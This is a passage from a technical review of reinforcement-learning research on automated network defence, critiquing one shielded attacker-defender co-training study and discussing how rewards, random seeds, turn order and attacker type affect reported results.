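The winning region also yields a shield, a table of the moves that keep the defender inside that region. People usually use shields to protect a system while it learns or operates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), agents with a shield did at least as well as agents without one in every test, and mostly learned better. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model it is built from.

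Hsain and Almuhammadi use the shield to keep both agents' training inside the winning region, but in practice it restricts only the defender. An attacker inside the region has no permitted move that leaves it, because the algorithm would have marked any position that allowed one. The attacker can therefore make any move its limit allows, while the shield blocks any defender move that risks breaking the requirement.

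### Five versions of one network

The operating point is the share of clean machines late in training, which Hsain and Almuhammadi call the defender dominance ratio. The table gives the average over ten seeds.

| Version of the network | Winning positions | Share of defender moves the shield blocks | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 23,730 | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Thirteen links instead of six | 23,310 | 61.8% | 22.7% |
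| Unlimited destruction | 20,526 | 64.0% | 47.5% |
| Two active machines required instead of three | 33,966 | 51.6% | 77.9% |
| VPN link removed | 23,858 | 61.3% | 80.7% |

The network with thirteen links and the network without the VPN link have winning regions that differ in size by only about 2%. But the defender keeps roughly one machine clean in the first network and roughly four in the second.

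The safety requirement explains why the winning region barely changes. It covers only the two critical machines and the number of active machines. In the thirteen-link network, the attacker can still reach the backup server only through the database. Compromised machines count as active, so the requirement doesn't protect the rest of the network. A defender could even satisfy it with no clean machines, by isolating the backup server while the attacker holds the other four.

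The networks also rank differently on the two measures. Relaxing the requirement to two active machines gives by far the largest winning region, but removing the VPN link leaves more machines clean. Unlimited destruction gives the smallest winning region, while the thirteen-link network has the fewest clean machines.

The first version of the study calls the clean share "structurally orthogonal" to the formal measures, which overstates the case. Eight of the ten pairs of networks rank in the same order on both measures. The correlations between the clean share and the formal measures reach 0.54 in size, but five versions of one network are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero or from a strong one. Hsain and Almuhammadi describe the correlations as observations about these five cases. The table does show that two networks with nearly the same winning region can have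 very different operating points.

The first version had five formal measures, and three of them rose and fell together almost perfectly (correlations of 0.985 or more). The second version keeps three: the relative size of the winning region, the freedom that the shield leaves, and steepness. Steepness measures how far the positions lost in the backward computation concentrate at one distance from a violation. If $p_k$ is the share of them that round $k$ adds, and there are $k_{\max}$ rounds, then

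$$\text{steepness} = 1 + \frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln k_{\max}}.$$

The steepness is 1 if a single round adds all the dangerous positions and 0 if every round adds the same number. In the reference network, the first round adds 88% of them, so most are one move from disaster, and the steepness is 0.62. The thirteen-link network also scores 0.62 and the network without the VPN link scores 0.635, so this measure barely distinguishes the three networks either.

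According to the first version, the VPN link "changes whether that defense actually succeeds against an adaptive adversary." That wording blurs the distinction between the two results. The certified defence succeeds in both networks, in the sense that the attacker can never force a violation, but the VPN link changes how many machines stay clean in the meantime.

### Quality that a requirement leaves open

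Computer scientists who design controllers met the same problem earlier. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) describes a controller that must grant each request for a shared resource within two steps. Three very different designs meet this requirement. One grants access all the time, even when there is no request. Another grants it as soon as a request arrives. The third waits a step whenever it can, so that one grant answers two requests.

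Bloem and colleagues compare the controllers by their average reward under the least favourable sequence of requests. They try two rewards, one that gives 1 for every step without a grant and one that gives 1 for every step without an unnecessary grant.

| Controller | Reward for few grants | Reward for few unnecessary grants |
|---|---|---|
| Always grants | 0 | 0 |
| Grants at once on request | 0 | 1 |
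| Waits when it can | 1/2 | 1 |

The controller that grants at once ties for worst under one reward and for best under the other. These are exact worst-case figures, computed without learning, so better training would not settle which ranking is right. To choose between the rankings, someone has to decide what the resource is for.

A certificate can cover quality as well as safety. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) gives a procedure for deciding whether a controller exists that meets a requirement and keeps its average payoff above a chosen threshold. For the five-machine network, the question would be whether a defence can protect the critical machines and keep at least 50% of all machines clean on average. Repeating the test with different thresholds would find the highest average share of clean machines that any defender can guarantee. The attacker's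 random returns, discussed below, would require a version of the method that allows for chance.

Strict safety requirements can also limit how well a system can perform. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly past buildings in wind that blew it off course 5% of the time. With a shield that allowed no risk of a crash within 20 steps, the drone learned to fly around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it take a shorter route between the buildings, and it ended up with a higher reward.

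The network shows the same trade-off. When Hsain and Almuhammadi required two active machines instead of three, the clean share rose from 53.9% to 77.9%. The machines, the links and the attacker's abilities were the same, but the defender could isolate more machines. The higher share isn't evidence of a sturdier network, because this version has to keep fewer machines active.

### How the reward sets the operating point

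The reward matters at least as much as the requirement. As described earlier, Hsain and Almuhammadi first rewarded the defender for clean machines and the attacker for compromised ones, and both agents ended up doing nothing. For example, with three clean machines and two compromised ones, the defender received 3 per step and the attacker 2. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying in that state forever is worth 60 to the defender and 40 to the attacker. Their combined reward was 5 per step as long as every machine was either clean or compromised, and it fell once either agent isolated or destroyed one, so fighting could leave both worse off.

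Under the zero-sum reward that replaced it, the defender receives 0.2 and the attacker −0.2 in the same state, so a truce no longer rewards both sides. If the attacker takes one more machine, the signs reverse.

The network, the requirement, the attacker's limit, the certificate and the shield were the same under both rewards. Only the operating point changed, from a standstill to a continuing fight. The clean share is therefore at most a property of the network, the specifications and the reward together, not of the network and its specifications alone, as the first version described it.

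Hsain and Almuhammadi had good reasons for the switch. Two agents that do nothing don't test a network, and a reward for causing or preventing violations would have had no effect, since violations can't happen inside the winning region. The new reward also matches the measure that the study reports. If $c$ is the share of clean machines, the defender receives $2c-1$ per step, so a clean share of 53.9% corresponds to an average reward of about 0.08.

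An owner may not care about the same thing. The reward counts all machines equally, so the share of clean machines is 60% both when the attacker holds the database and the gateway and when the defender has isolated the web server and the workstation. Most owners would much prefer the second situation. Giving the database more weight would change what both agents optimise for, and could change which network scores best.

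The reward also leaves out how useful a link is to the people who need it. Removing a link before the game starts carries no penalty for the defender and gives the attacker fewer options, so the best-scoring layout has no links. This does not matter for a forgotten VPN connection, but a comparison of links that people use would need to include the harm of losing them.

A further choice concerns how often the attacker comes back. Once all machines are clean, a new intrusion begins with a probability of 0.1, so the defender enjoys an average of ten steps with a fully clean network. Suppose that clearing an intrusion takes 20 steps, during which 60% of machines are clean. The overall share is then

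$$\frac{20\times 0.6 + 10\times 1}{30} = 73\%.$$

If the probability were 0.02, the average wait would be 50 steps and the share would be 89%. On a network where the defender never clears out the attacker, the probability would make no difference. Changing this probability can therefore widen or narrow the gap between two layouts.

Hsain and Almuhammadi reply to a related worry in the first version, that these quiet periods might inflate the clean share. They argue that the reward discourages the defender from isolating the gateway in advance, because an isolated machine no longer counts as clean. This answers the concern that the defender might exploit the rule, but the dependence on the probability remains even if the defender behaves sensibly.

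### What the learners add

Even with the reward fixed, the clean share would be a property of the game only if the agents played it well. The first version is inconsistent about whether they did. It describes the attacker's share of the network as the result "when both agents play optimally within the shield's constraints," but also states that the agents have not provably reached an equilibrium. The second version uses the more cautious phrase "adaptive operating quality."

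Both agents were still exploring when Hsain and Almuhammadi measured the result. The share of random moves started at 50% and never fell below 10%, so in about 19% of exchanges (one move from each side), at least one agent was choosing at random among its permitted moves. The clean share therefore describes this partly random play, not the policies the agents had learned.

The effect of random moves may differ from one network to another. Suppose two systems each have one machine, and a defender that never makes a random move keeps it clean all the time. In both, a random move lets the attacker in after 20 clean steps on average. The machine is clean 95% of the time if recovery takes one step, but 80% if it takes five. The two systems then have the same value but different operating points.

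Some of the gap between 22.7% and 80.7% could be of this kind, since extra links give the attacker more ways to exploit a mistake. An owner may well want to know how much damage mistakes do, because real operators make them, but that differs from how well the best defence can do. Replaying 200 episodes with exploration switched off would separate the two. It would take about three seconds, since a full run of 3,000 episodes took 50.

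The agents' tables also leave out part of each position, so the agents can't always tell how many destructions the attacker has left. What they learn blends situations in which it has one left with situations in which it has none. When destruction is unlimited, the count doesn't matter and the tables leave out nothing relevant. That version therefore differs from the reference in what the agents effectively know as well as in what the attacker may do.

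The discount factor also makes the agents plan over a shorter period than the clean share measures. At 0.95, the first 60 steps from any moment carry about 95% of the weight in the agents' decisions, while the clean share averages over 1,000 steps. A repair that lowers reward at first and helps only after a hundred steps would improve the reported share, but the agents have almost no reason to make it.

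The direction of the effect is predictable without training for three of the four changes to the network. Removing the VPN link takes moves away from the attacker and none from the defender, so the exact value can't get worse for the defender. Relaxing the requirement gives the defender more permitted moves, so the value can't get worse then either. Unlimited destruction gives the attacker more moves and tightens the defender's shield, so the value can't get better. At the end of training, the clean share had moved in the predicted direction in all three cases.

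Earlier in training, the defender kept more machines clean against an attacker with unlimited destruction than in the reference network. It fell behind the reference only at episode 1,769 of 3,000, so a researcher who stopped after 1,500 episodes would have concluded that unlimited destruction helps the defender. Giving the attacker more options could not help the defender if both sides played optimally, because the attacker can always ignore the extra ones. The early ranking came from how the agents learn, possibly because the tighter shield blocked more of the defender's bad moves while the agents were still choosing largely at random.

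### The missing exact solution

The game is small enough to solve exactly, with 23,730 positions in the winning region. The rewards add up to zero, and because the players take turns, the formula given earlier for the value of a state needs only a maximum on the defender's turn and a minimum on the attacker's.

A computer can start with all values at zero and repeatedly apply the formula to every position. In positions where a new intrusion may begin, it averages over the possible outcomes. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, every value is between −20 and 20, and each sweep through the positions multiplies the largest possible error by 0.95. After 149 sweeps, the error is below 0.01.

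That amounts to about 3.5 million position updates, compared with 3 million steps in a single training run. Each update takes longer than a learning step because it has to compare all the moves in a position, but the whole calculation is still small compared with the study's fifty training runs.

Faster methods exist for larger games. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) analyses an algorithm that repeatedly improves one player's policy against the other's best response. The paper proves that, with a fixed discount factor, the algorithm finds the exact solution in a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves available in the game.

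Neither version of the study, appendices included, compares the clean share with an exact solution. This is the most important gap in its evidence, because the comparison would show how much of the result comes from the game itself and how much from imperfect learning. A researcher could run the exact policies for 1,000-step episodes and measure the clean share in the same way. If it were near 54% for the reference network and near 23% for the thirteen-link network, the learned figures would be a good guide to each network's defensibility. If the exact figures were, say, 70% and 65%, most of the reported difference would come from imperfect play.

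The same kind of calculation would make the best-response test from the previous section exact, with no risk that a newly trained opponent gets stuck. It would also show which of the two agents plays worse.

Hsain and Almuhammadi acknowledge in the first version that the training does not meet the conditions of the convergence proofs for minimax Q-learning. The agents kept exploring, as the proofs require, but their learning rate stayed at 0.05 instead of shrinking. They support their reading with the stable results late in training and the close agreement between seeds, though ten runs with the same settings can share the same error.

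It remains unclear whether the agents reached the unique equilibrium of the shielded game. Being close to any equilibrium would be enough, since all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value.

The first version also lists the settings that Hsain and Almuhammadi did not vary. They don't know whether the five networks would keep their order with another learning rate, discount factor or exploration schedule. All five networks are also variants of a single layout, so the results may not carry over to networks with a different structure. All fifty runs together take about 42 minutes, so a researcher could try twenty combinations of settings in about 14 hours.

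Size is a harder limit. According to Hsain and Almuhammadi, listing every position is practical only up to about seven machines. Seven machines give 3.75 million positions, and the thirteen machines of CAGE Challenge 2 would give about 59 billion if counted the same way. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods for computing shields can handle billions of states, but a realistic company network would have far more.

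Learning agents are most useful on networks of that size, where nobody can check their results against an exact answer. To find out how far to trust them, a researcher could solve many small layouts of five to seven machines exactly, train agents on the same layouts, and see how often the learned clean shares rank the layouts in the same order as the exact solutions.

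## Why one training run is not enough

Suppose a researcher trains an attacker and a defender once on each of two networks, and the defender keeps 78% of the machines clean on the first and 81% on the second. The second network may be easier to defend, but the gap could also come from the seed, the learning rate, when training stopped, or a detail of the code. Repeating the training with new seeds tests only whether the seed explains the gap, so a result can hold across many seeds and still depend on choices that have nothing to do with the network.

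### What a new seed changes

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a strain of laboratory rat and each trained agent to a single animal. One rat's trip through a maze would not be enough to judge the strain. Agents differ even with the same hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as learning rate and network size. They usually start from different random weights. They also learn from different experience, because chance events and an agent's own early actions determine what it sees next. Patterson and colleagues trained thirty agents on a simple maze that all of them could learn, and still found a large difference between the best and the worst.

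In co-training, each agent's luck also affects what the other experiences. If the defender happens to find a good move early, the attacker gets fewer chances to practise the later stages of an attack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that even reusing the seed may not reproduce a run exactly, since some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly between executions.

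More test episodes can't replace more training runs. Say a researcher trains $n$ pairs of agents and tests each pair for $m$ episodes. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of the same run, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{m}\right).$$

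Testing a single attacker-defender pair for a million episodes makes the sampling error in its measured performance negligible, but does not reduce the variation between training runs. The researcher learns precisely how that pair plays, but not how a pair from another run would play.

### One more run on the five-machine network

Hsain and Almuhammadi trained ten pairs of agents on each version of their network, which makes it possible to work out what a single run would have told them. For the reference network, the 95% confidence interval for the average share of clean machines runs from 52.4% to 55.3%. It would be a mistake to expect the next run to land in that range, because the interval describes the average of many runs. With $n$ runs, an average of $\bar x$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the two ranges are

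$$\text{average: } \bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{one new run: } \bar x \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}.$$

For ten runs, $t$ is 2.26. The published interval extends 1.45 percentage points on either side of the average, so $s$ is about 2.0 points. With ten runs, the range for a new run is always $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, times as wide as the interval for the average.

| Version of the network | Average clean share | 95% interval for the average | Standard deviation between runs | 95% range for one new run |
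|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 53.9% | 52.4–55.3% | 2.0 points | 49–59% |
| Thirteen links instead of six | 22.7% | 21.6–23.7% | 1.5 points | 19–26% |
| Unlimited destruction | 47.5% | 47.2–47.9% | 0.5 points | 46–49% |
| Two active machines required | 77.9% | 77.4–78.3% | 0.6 points | 76–79% |
| VPN link removed | 80.7% | 79.4–82.1% | 1.9 points | 76–85% |

The last two columns assume that runs follow a normal distribution, which ten runs can't confirm.

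The two best versions are 2.8 points apart on average. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.9^2+0.6^2}\approx 2.0$ points, so the average gap is 1.4 standard deviations. Comparing one run of each would therefore give the wrong ranking about 8% of the time. Averaging two runs of each would cut this to about 2%, and averaging three would cut it to less than 1%.

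The other comparisons are much more reliable. The next smallest gap, between the reference network and the one with unlimited destruction, is 6.4 points, and comparing one run of each would reverse their order only about one time in a thousand. Ten runs are therefore more than enough to rank these five networks under the study's own settings.

### Settings, code and stopping time

The narrow intervals do not measure the effect of the settings that Hsain and Almuhammadi left unchanged, and experiments elsewhere suggest that settings can affect the results far more than the seed does.

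Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained several standard algorithms on simulated robots, with five runs for each condition. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, PPO averaged a reward of 2,201 with two small layers in its policy network and −1,180 with two larger ones. The standard errors were only 323 and 444. Average reward also varied ninefold among three published implementations of TRPO, an older relative of PPO, which scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task with the same size of network. A paper that names only the algorithm therefore omits a detail that can greatly change the result.

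For network defence, the best evidence comes from McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). They used PPO to train defenders against scripted attackers on MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of CAGE Challenge 2. One group of runs used default settings, and three others each changed one setting, either the learning rate, the discount factor or PPO's limit on the size of each update. Each group had twenty runs of 2.5 million steps. Changing a single setting produced very different final rewards.

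In the same experiment, the curves had roughly levelled off by the end of training with the default settings or the changed update limit. With the other two changes, the defenders were still improving and their results varied more from run to run. The ranking of the four groups at 2.5 million steps therefore partly reflects how fast they learn, and it could change with more training.

McFadden and colleagues also point out that at 500,000 steps, the upper end of the confidence interval for the group with the changed learning rate would have ranked second, well above the group's average. Single runs are even more misleading than this suggests, because by the formula above, the range for one new run is about 4.6 times as wide as the interval for the average of twenty runs.

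The ranking of the five-machine networks also depends on when training stops. For more than half of training, unlimited destruction seemed to help the defender. Hsain and Almuhammadi attribute this to the attacker's random moves. The attacker has fifteen actions, five of which spread to another machine and five of which destroy one. Only spreading reduces the number of clean machines. An attacker with no limit on destruction picks a spreading action in one third of its random moves. An attacker limited to two destructions has ten actions left once it has used them, so half of its random moves are then attempts to spread. The limited attacker therefore does more damage while both sides are still exploring heavily. This effect occurs in all ten seeds, so averaging over them doesn't remove it.

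Varying the settings along with the seeds is often a better use of the same computing time. Suppose that reasonable settings shift the clean share with a standard deviation of 5 points, and seeds shift it with a standard deviation of 2. Fifty runs under one setting give an average whose standard error, counting both sources, is

$$\sqrt{5^2+\frac{2^2}{50}}\approx 5.0 \text{ points.}$$

Five runs under each of ten settings also make fifty runs, but the standard error falls to

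$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{10}+\frac{2^2}{50}}\approx 1.6 \text{ points.}$$

Researchers comparing networks should test each one under the same ten settings and count how often the ranking stays the same. A network that ranks first under nine of the ten settings is a much stronger candidate than one that ranks first by a wide margin under a single setting.

### Which equilibrium a run reaches

A game can have many equilibria, and different runs may approach different ones. In a zero-sum game this doesn't affect the payoff. Let $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ be two equilibria, with the defender's policy first, and let $u$ be the defender's expected loss. Then

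$$u(x',y')\;\le\;u(x,y')\;\le\;u(x,y).$$

The first step holds because a defender at the second equilibrium can't lower its loss by switching from $x'$ to $x$. The second holds because an attacker at the first equilibrium can't gain by switching from $y$ to $y'$. The loss at the second equilibrium is therefore no higher than at the first. By the same argument with the equilibria swapped, it is no lower either, so all three losses are equal.

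Suppose the defender in the two-server game can guard A equally well with a firewall or a monitoring tool. It must still guard A three quarters of the time, but it can split that time between the two methods in any way. In one training run, the defender may learn to guard A only with the firewall, and in another, only with the monitoring tool. The two policies look very different, but both lose 3/4 per attack on average.

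The middle term of the inequality also provides a test that takes little compute. It implies that a defender from one equilibrium and an attacker from another still produce the value of the game. Ten training runs produce ten defenders and ten attackers, which make a hundred possible pairs. If all the runs had reached an equilibrium, every pair would give the same average, apart from chance. A defender that loses 0.75 to its own attacker and 1.2 to the attacker from another run can't be at an equilibrium, however closely the ten original averages agree. Passing the test doesn't prove that the runs reached an equilibrium, since all ten attackers may have missed the same weakness.

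This protection doesn't apply to learners that stop short of an equilibrium. Two agents that circle the equilibrium of the two-server game can show any loss between 0.58 and 1.00, depending on when training stops. Separate runs can also all give the same wrong loss. If every run of alternating training starts with the defender guarding A and stops after the attacker's second stage, they all end with a loss of 3. The confidence interval then has zero width, even though the true value is 0.75.

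In general-sum games, separate training runs can reach equilibria with different payoffs. In the following game, loosely modelled on the truce in Hsain and Almuhammadi's first version, each side chooses between holding back and escalating. Each cell lists the defender's reward first.

| | Attacker holds back | Attacker escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defender escalates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

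If the opponent holds back with probability $h$, holding back earns $3h$ on average and escalating earns $2h+(1-h)=h+1$. Holding back is better when $h$ is above one half. Both sides holding back is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both sides escalating.

Suppose two agents shift probability smoothly toward the better action, as in the learning equations given earlier. They end in a truce if their starting probabilities of holding back add up to more than 1, and in open conflict if the sum is less than 1. With random starting points, half of the runs earn 3 per step and the other half earn 1. The average is 2, which no run earns, and adding more runs would only narrow the confidence interval around it. A researcher has to plot the individual runs to see the two groups.

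A few training runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten ends in a particular equilibrium, the chance of never seeing it is 59% with five runs and 35% with ten, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A similar problem can arise in a zero-sum game when training gets stuck with some seeds, as PSRO did in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison.

### What security papers report

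McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, from malware detection to network defence. They started from 1,603 papers and kept those that appeared at a leading venue or were cited more than ten times a year, among other criteria. Two reviewers judged each paper separately, and where the evidence was ambiguous they chose the milder verdict.

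| What the paper should show | Missing | Partly there | Fully there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation over several training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| Convergence before training ended | 42.4% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Hyperparameters | 31.8% | 36.4% | 31.8% |

For more than half of these papers, a reader can't tell whether the main result would hold in a second run. The most common of the eleven failings in the review is a lack of full evidence that the agents converged, which affects 71.2% of the papers. The agents in those papers may still have converged.

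The review by McFadden and colleagues excluded multi-agent work and methods that learn with tables, so its percentages don't describe co-training studies like Hsain and Almuhammadi's. Its standard for convergence, that training curves visibly stabilise, is reasonable when one agent learns in a fixed environment. It would be too lenient for co-training, because two agents that learn from each other can produce the same curves while they circle an equilibrium. It also isn't safe to reuse settings from other studies. The default configuration in the MiniCAGE experiment gives PPO no bonus for random behaviour, whereas Rudolph and colleagues got their best results in adversarial board games with a sizeable bonus.

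Reporting many runs doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues retrained Link, an agent that searches web applications for places where an attacker could inject a script. The original version described several different situations to the agent identically, and the revised version distinguished them. Over twenty runs of each version, the share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, which they call a significant improvement. But the 95% intervals, 59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%, overlap heavily. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −7 to +28 points, so the data are compatible with no improvement. The first interval also implies a standard deviation of about 34 points between runs, so a single run of the original version could have found almost all the vulnerabilities or very few.

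### How many runs

The first warnings came from experiments that compared an algorithm with itself. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.) *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had found the same effect shortly before. Both experiments show that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five and some of them will look uneven.

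In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and counted how often a test set to a 5% error rate declared the groups different. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap was wrong about 10% of the time. It draws new samples from the observed runs, with repetition, and uses the spread of their averages as the confidence interval, but five runs are too few to represent the range of possible results.

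Too few runs can also hide a real difference. When Colas and colleagues compared two variants of the algorithm with five runs each, they calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they had observed. With ten runs each, the chance fell to 19%, and they found a clear difference using the test. They recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot study to estimate the spread, and then more runs than the calculation requires.

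A standard approximation gives the number of runs per network for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\Delta$ at the 5% level:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

If the clean share varies between runs by 2 points on both networks, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 16 runs on each, and a 1-point gap takes about 63. A researcher who compares every pair among five networks makes ten comparisons. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the error rate by the number of comparisons, so the researcher would test each pair at 0.5% instead of 5%. Hsain and Almuhammadi's closest pair passes this stricter test, with a p-value of about 0.001.

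Agarwal and colleagues studied this problem for benchmarks where a hundred runs take too much computation. Most papers on one such benchmark, a set of 26 Atari games, had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on it, then drew smaller samples of those runs to see what a typical study would have reported. They found that estimating the median score precisely took 50 to 100 runs, and that one published ranking was probably reversed.

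"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" partly conflicts with the advice of Colas and colleagues. It recommends bootstrap intervals even for three to ten runs, and it advises against significance tests because they reduce the evidence to a yes or no. The conflict over the bootstrap is smaller than it looks, because three runs on each of 26 games provide 78 scores to draw from, while three runs on one network provide only three. A study of a single network should therefore follow Colas and colleagues and avoid the bootstrap below about 20 runs. Reporting an interval for the difference between two networks fits both sets of advice, because it shows the size of the gap and whether zero is plausible.

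McFadden and colleagues set the minimum for security research at five runs and encourage 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Henderson and colleagues had noted earlier that no fixed number suits every study. For example, three runs would have been enough to tell most of Hsain and Almuhammadi's networks apart, but 20 were too few for the comparison with Link.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, summarise a workshop of 25 specialists, who regarded several independent training runs as essential and average reward as insufficient. They suggest recording which machines the attacker hits and where the defender acts, as well as the reward.

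### The best run and the worst run

Some studies train several agents and report only the best. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* mentions that several well-known codebases include a search for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who choose among seeds can unknowingly run into the multiple comparisons problem, in which some result looks good by luck, given many tries.

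If results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the reference version of the five-machine network, reporting only the best run would raise the clean share from 53.9% to about 57%. This practice favours unreliable methods, because it inflates results more when runs vary more.

In security, the worst runs deserve more attention than the best, because an owner installs a single trained defender, and an intruder faces that agent rather than an average over several runs. McFadden and colleagues recommend reporting the conditional value at risk, which is the average of a chosen share of the results, such as the worst 10%, or the two worst of 20 runs. For general benchmarks, Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. This gives a stable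 comparison of algorithms, but with 20 defenders it discards the five worst.

Comparing versions by their worst run instead of their average can change a decision. Removing the VPN link beats relaxing the safety requirement by 2.8 points on average, but the results without the link vary three times as much. If we compare the expected worst of ten runs, the lead shrinks to about 0.9 points, with 77.8% for removing the link and 76.9% for relaxing the requirement.

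In co-training, a defender may do badly because it is weak or because its attacker is unusually good. The researcher can tell which by testing the attacker from the worst run against the defenders from all the other runs. If the attacker does well only against its own defender, that defender was weak, and another run may provide a better one. If it beats all of them, it learned an effective strategy that the other attackers did not. The worst run is then the most informative about the network, and averaging its result with the rest would hide this.

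### What a single run can show

Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from studies that explain how an algorithm behaves in general. One run is enough for a demonstration. If a trained attacker gets past a frozen defender in 90 of 100 fresh episodes, a successful attack on that defender exists in the simulator, even if the next twenty training runs fail to find it. The attacks on the Go programs and the humanoid runner were demonstrations, and a single successful attacker was enough to refute the claim that the defence was secure.

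A single run can also set an upper limit on the value of a zero-sum game if the researcher can calculate an exact best response to the trained defender. The limit is valid whichever random seed the run used, because it follows from that calculation.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defender is secure. If 20 new attackers all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This figure applies only to attackers trained with the same algorithm and settings, and a real intruder may use entirely different methods.

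Finally, one success doesn't show how hard an attack is to find. If one of 20 trained attackers succeeds, the training method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. An attacker with the same simulator would therefore expect to need somewhere between four and about a thousand training runs.

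## From the simulated game to the real system

Even if ten training runs agree, no newly trained attacker finds a weakness, and the average loss matches the exact value of the game, the result still describes a game that a programmer wrote, with a fixed list of actions, a turn order, a set of penalties and a last step. A real intruder doesn't follow these rules. How well the result applies to the real network depends on how much it changes when the rules change, and several recent experiments have tested this.

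### Who moves first

In a real network, attackers and defenders can act at any time, but a simulator advances in steps, so its programmer has to decide whose action takes effect first. In the two-server game, this decision determines the outcome, because whoever moves second has the advantage.

McFadden and colleagues measured the effect of turn order in MiniCAGE, the lightweight version of CAGE Challenge 2, where a perfect score is zero. They trained defenders under one turn order and tested them under others.

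| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender trained to move first scores −17.2 when it moves first and −72.7 when the attacker does. The 95% interval for the second score runs from −79.9 to −65.6, so chance doesn't explain the drop. The network and the attacker's abilities were the same in both tests.

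Training under random order, a common remedy for this kind of brittleness, produced a weaker defender than always training with the attacker first, even when the test used random order.

It isn't clear whether defender-first or attacker-first is the normal order. McFadden and colleagues describe defender-first as the benchmark's original order, but *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives attacker-first as the standard.

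The turn order also affects what the score leaves out. Suppose the attacker holds two machines and takes a third, and the defender cleans one of them later in the same step. A simulator that counts compromised machines only at the end of the step records two, so the reward doesn't reflect that the attacker briefly held three. On a real network, the intruder might have had time to copy a password file. Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and score the step by the larger count, which is three here.

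A defender that moves first in each turn can't undo the attacker's move before the turn is scored. This probably explains why, in *Less is more?* (2025), the network was harder to defend under every reward function tested when the defender moved first instead of the attacker.

### Which attacker

McFadden and colleagues also changed the attacker between training and testing, this time with the defender always moving first. They used the benchmark's two scripted attackers, the direct one and the one that wanders through the network.

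| Attacker in training | Tested on direct attacker | Tested on wandering attacker | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained on the direct attacker does very well against that attacker but not against the other. Training on both attackers avoids the worst result but doesn't produce a defender that is good against both. In the last column, the defender trained on both leads the one trained on the direct attacker by only 1.2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

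These scores are not necessarily the best a defender can achieve on this network. KEEP, a defender that Potteiger and colleagues tested in the full version of the same benchmark, scored −14.9 against the direct attacker and −16.8 against the wandering one. The two simulators differ in details, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a single defender can handle both attackers.

In an earlier study, *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) varied the attacker's goal. They used two learning attackers that could take the same actions on a simulated network. One was a ransomware attacker like the one in their earlier study of pessimistic training, and the other was a spy that needed data from a single valuable machine. Two defenders trained against one attacker each. Two others faced an attacker chosen at random in each training round.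 One of these, the hierarchical defender, could switch between two sub-policies.

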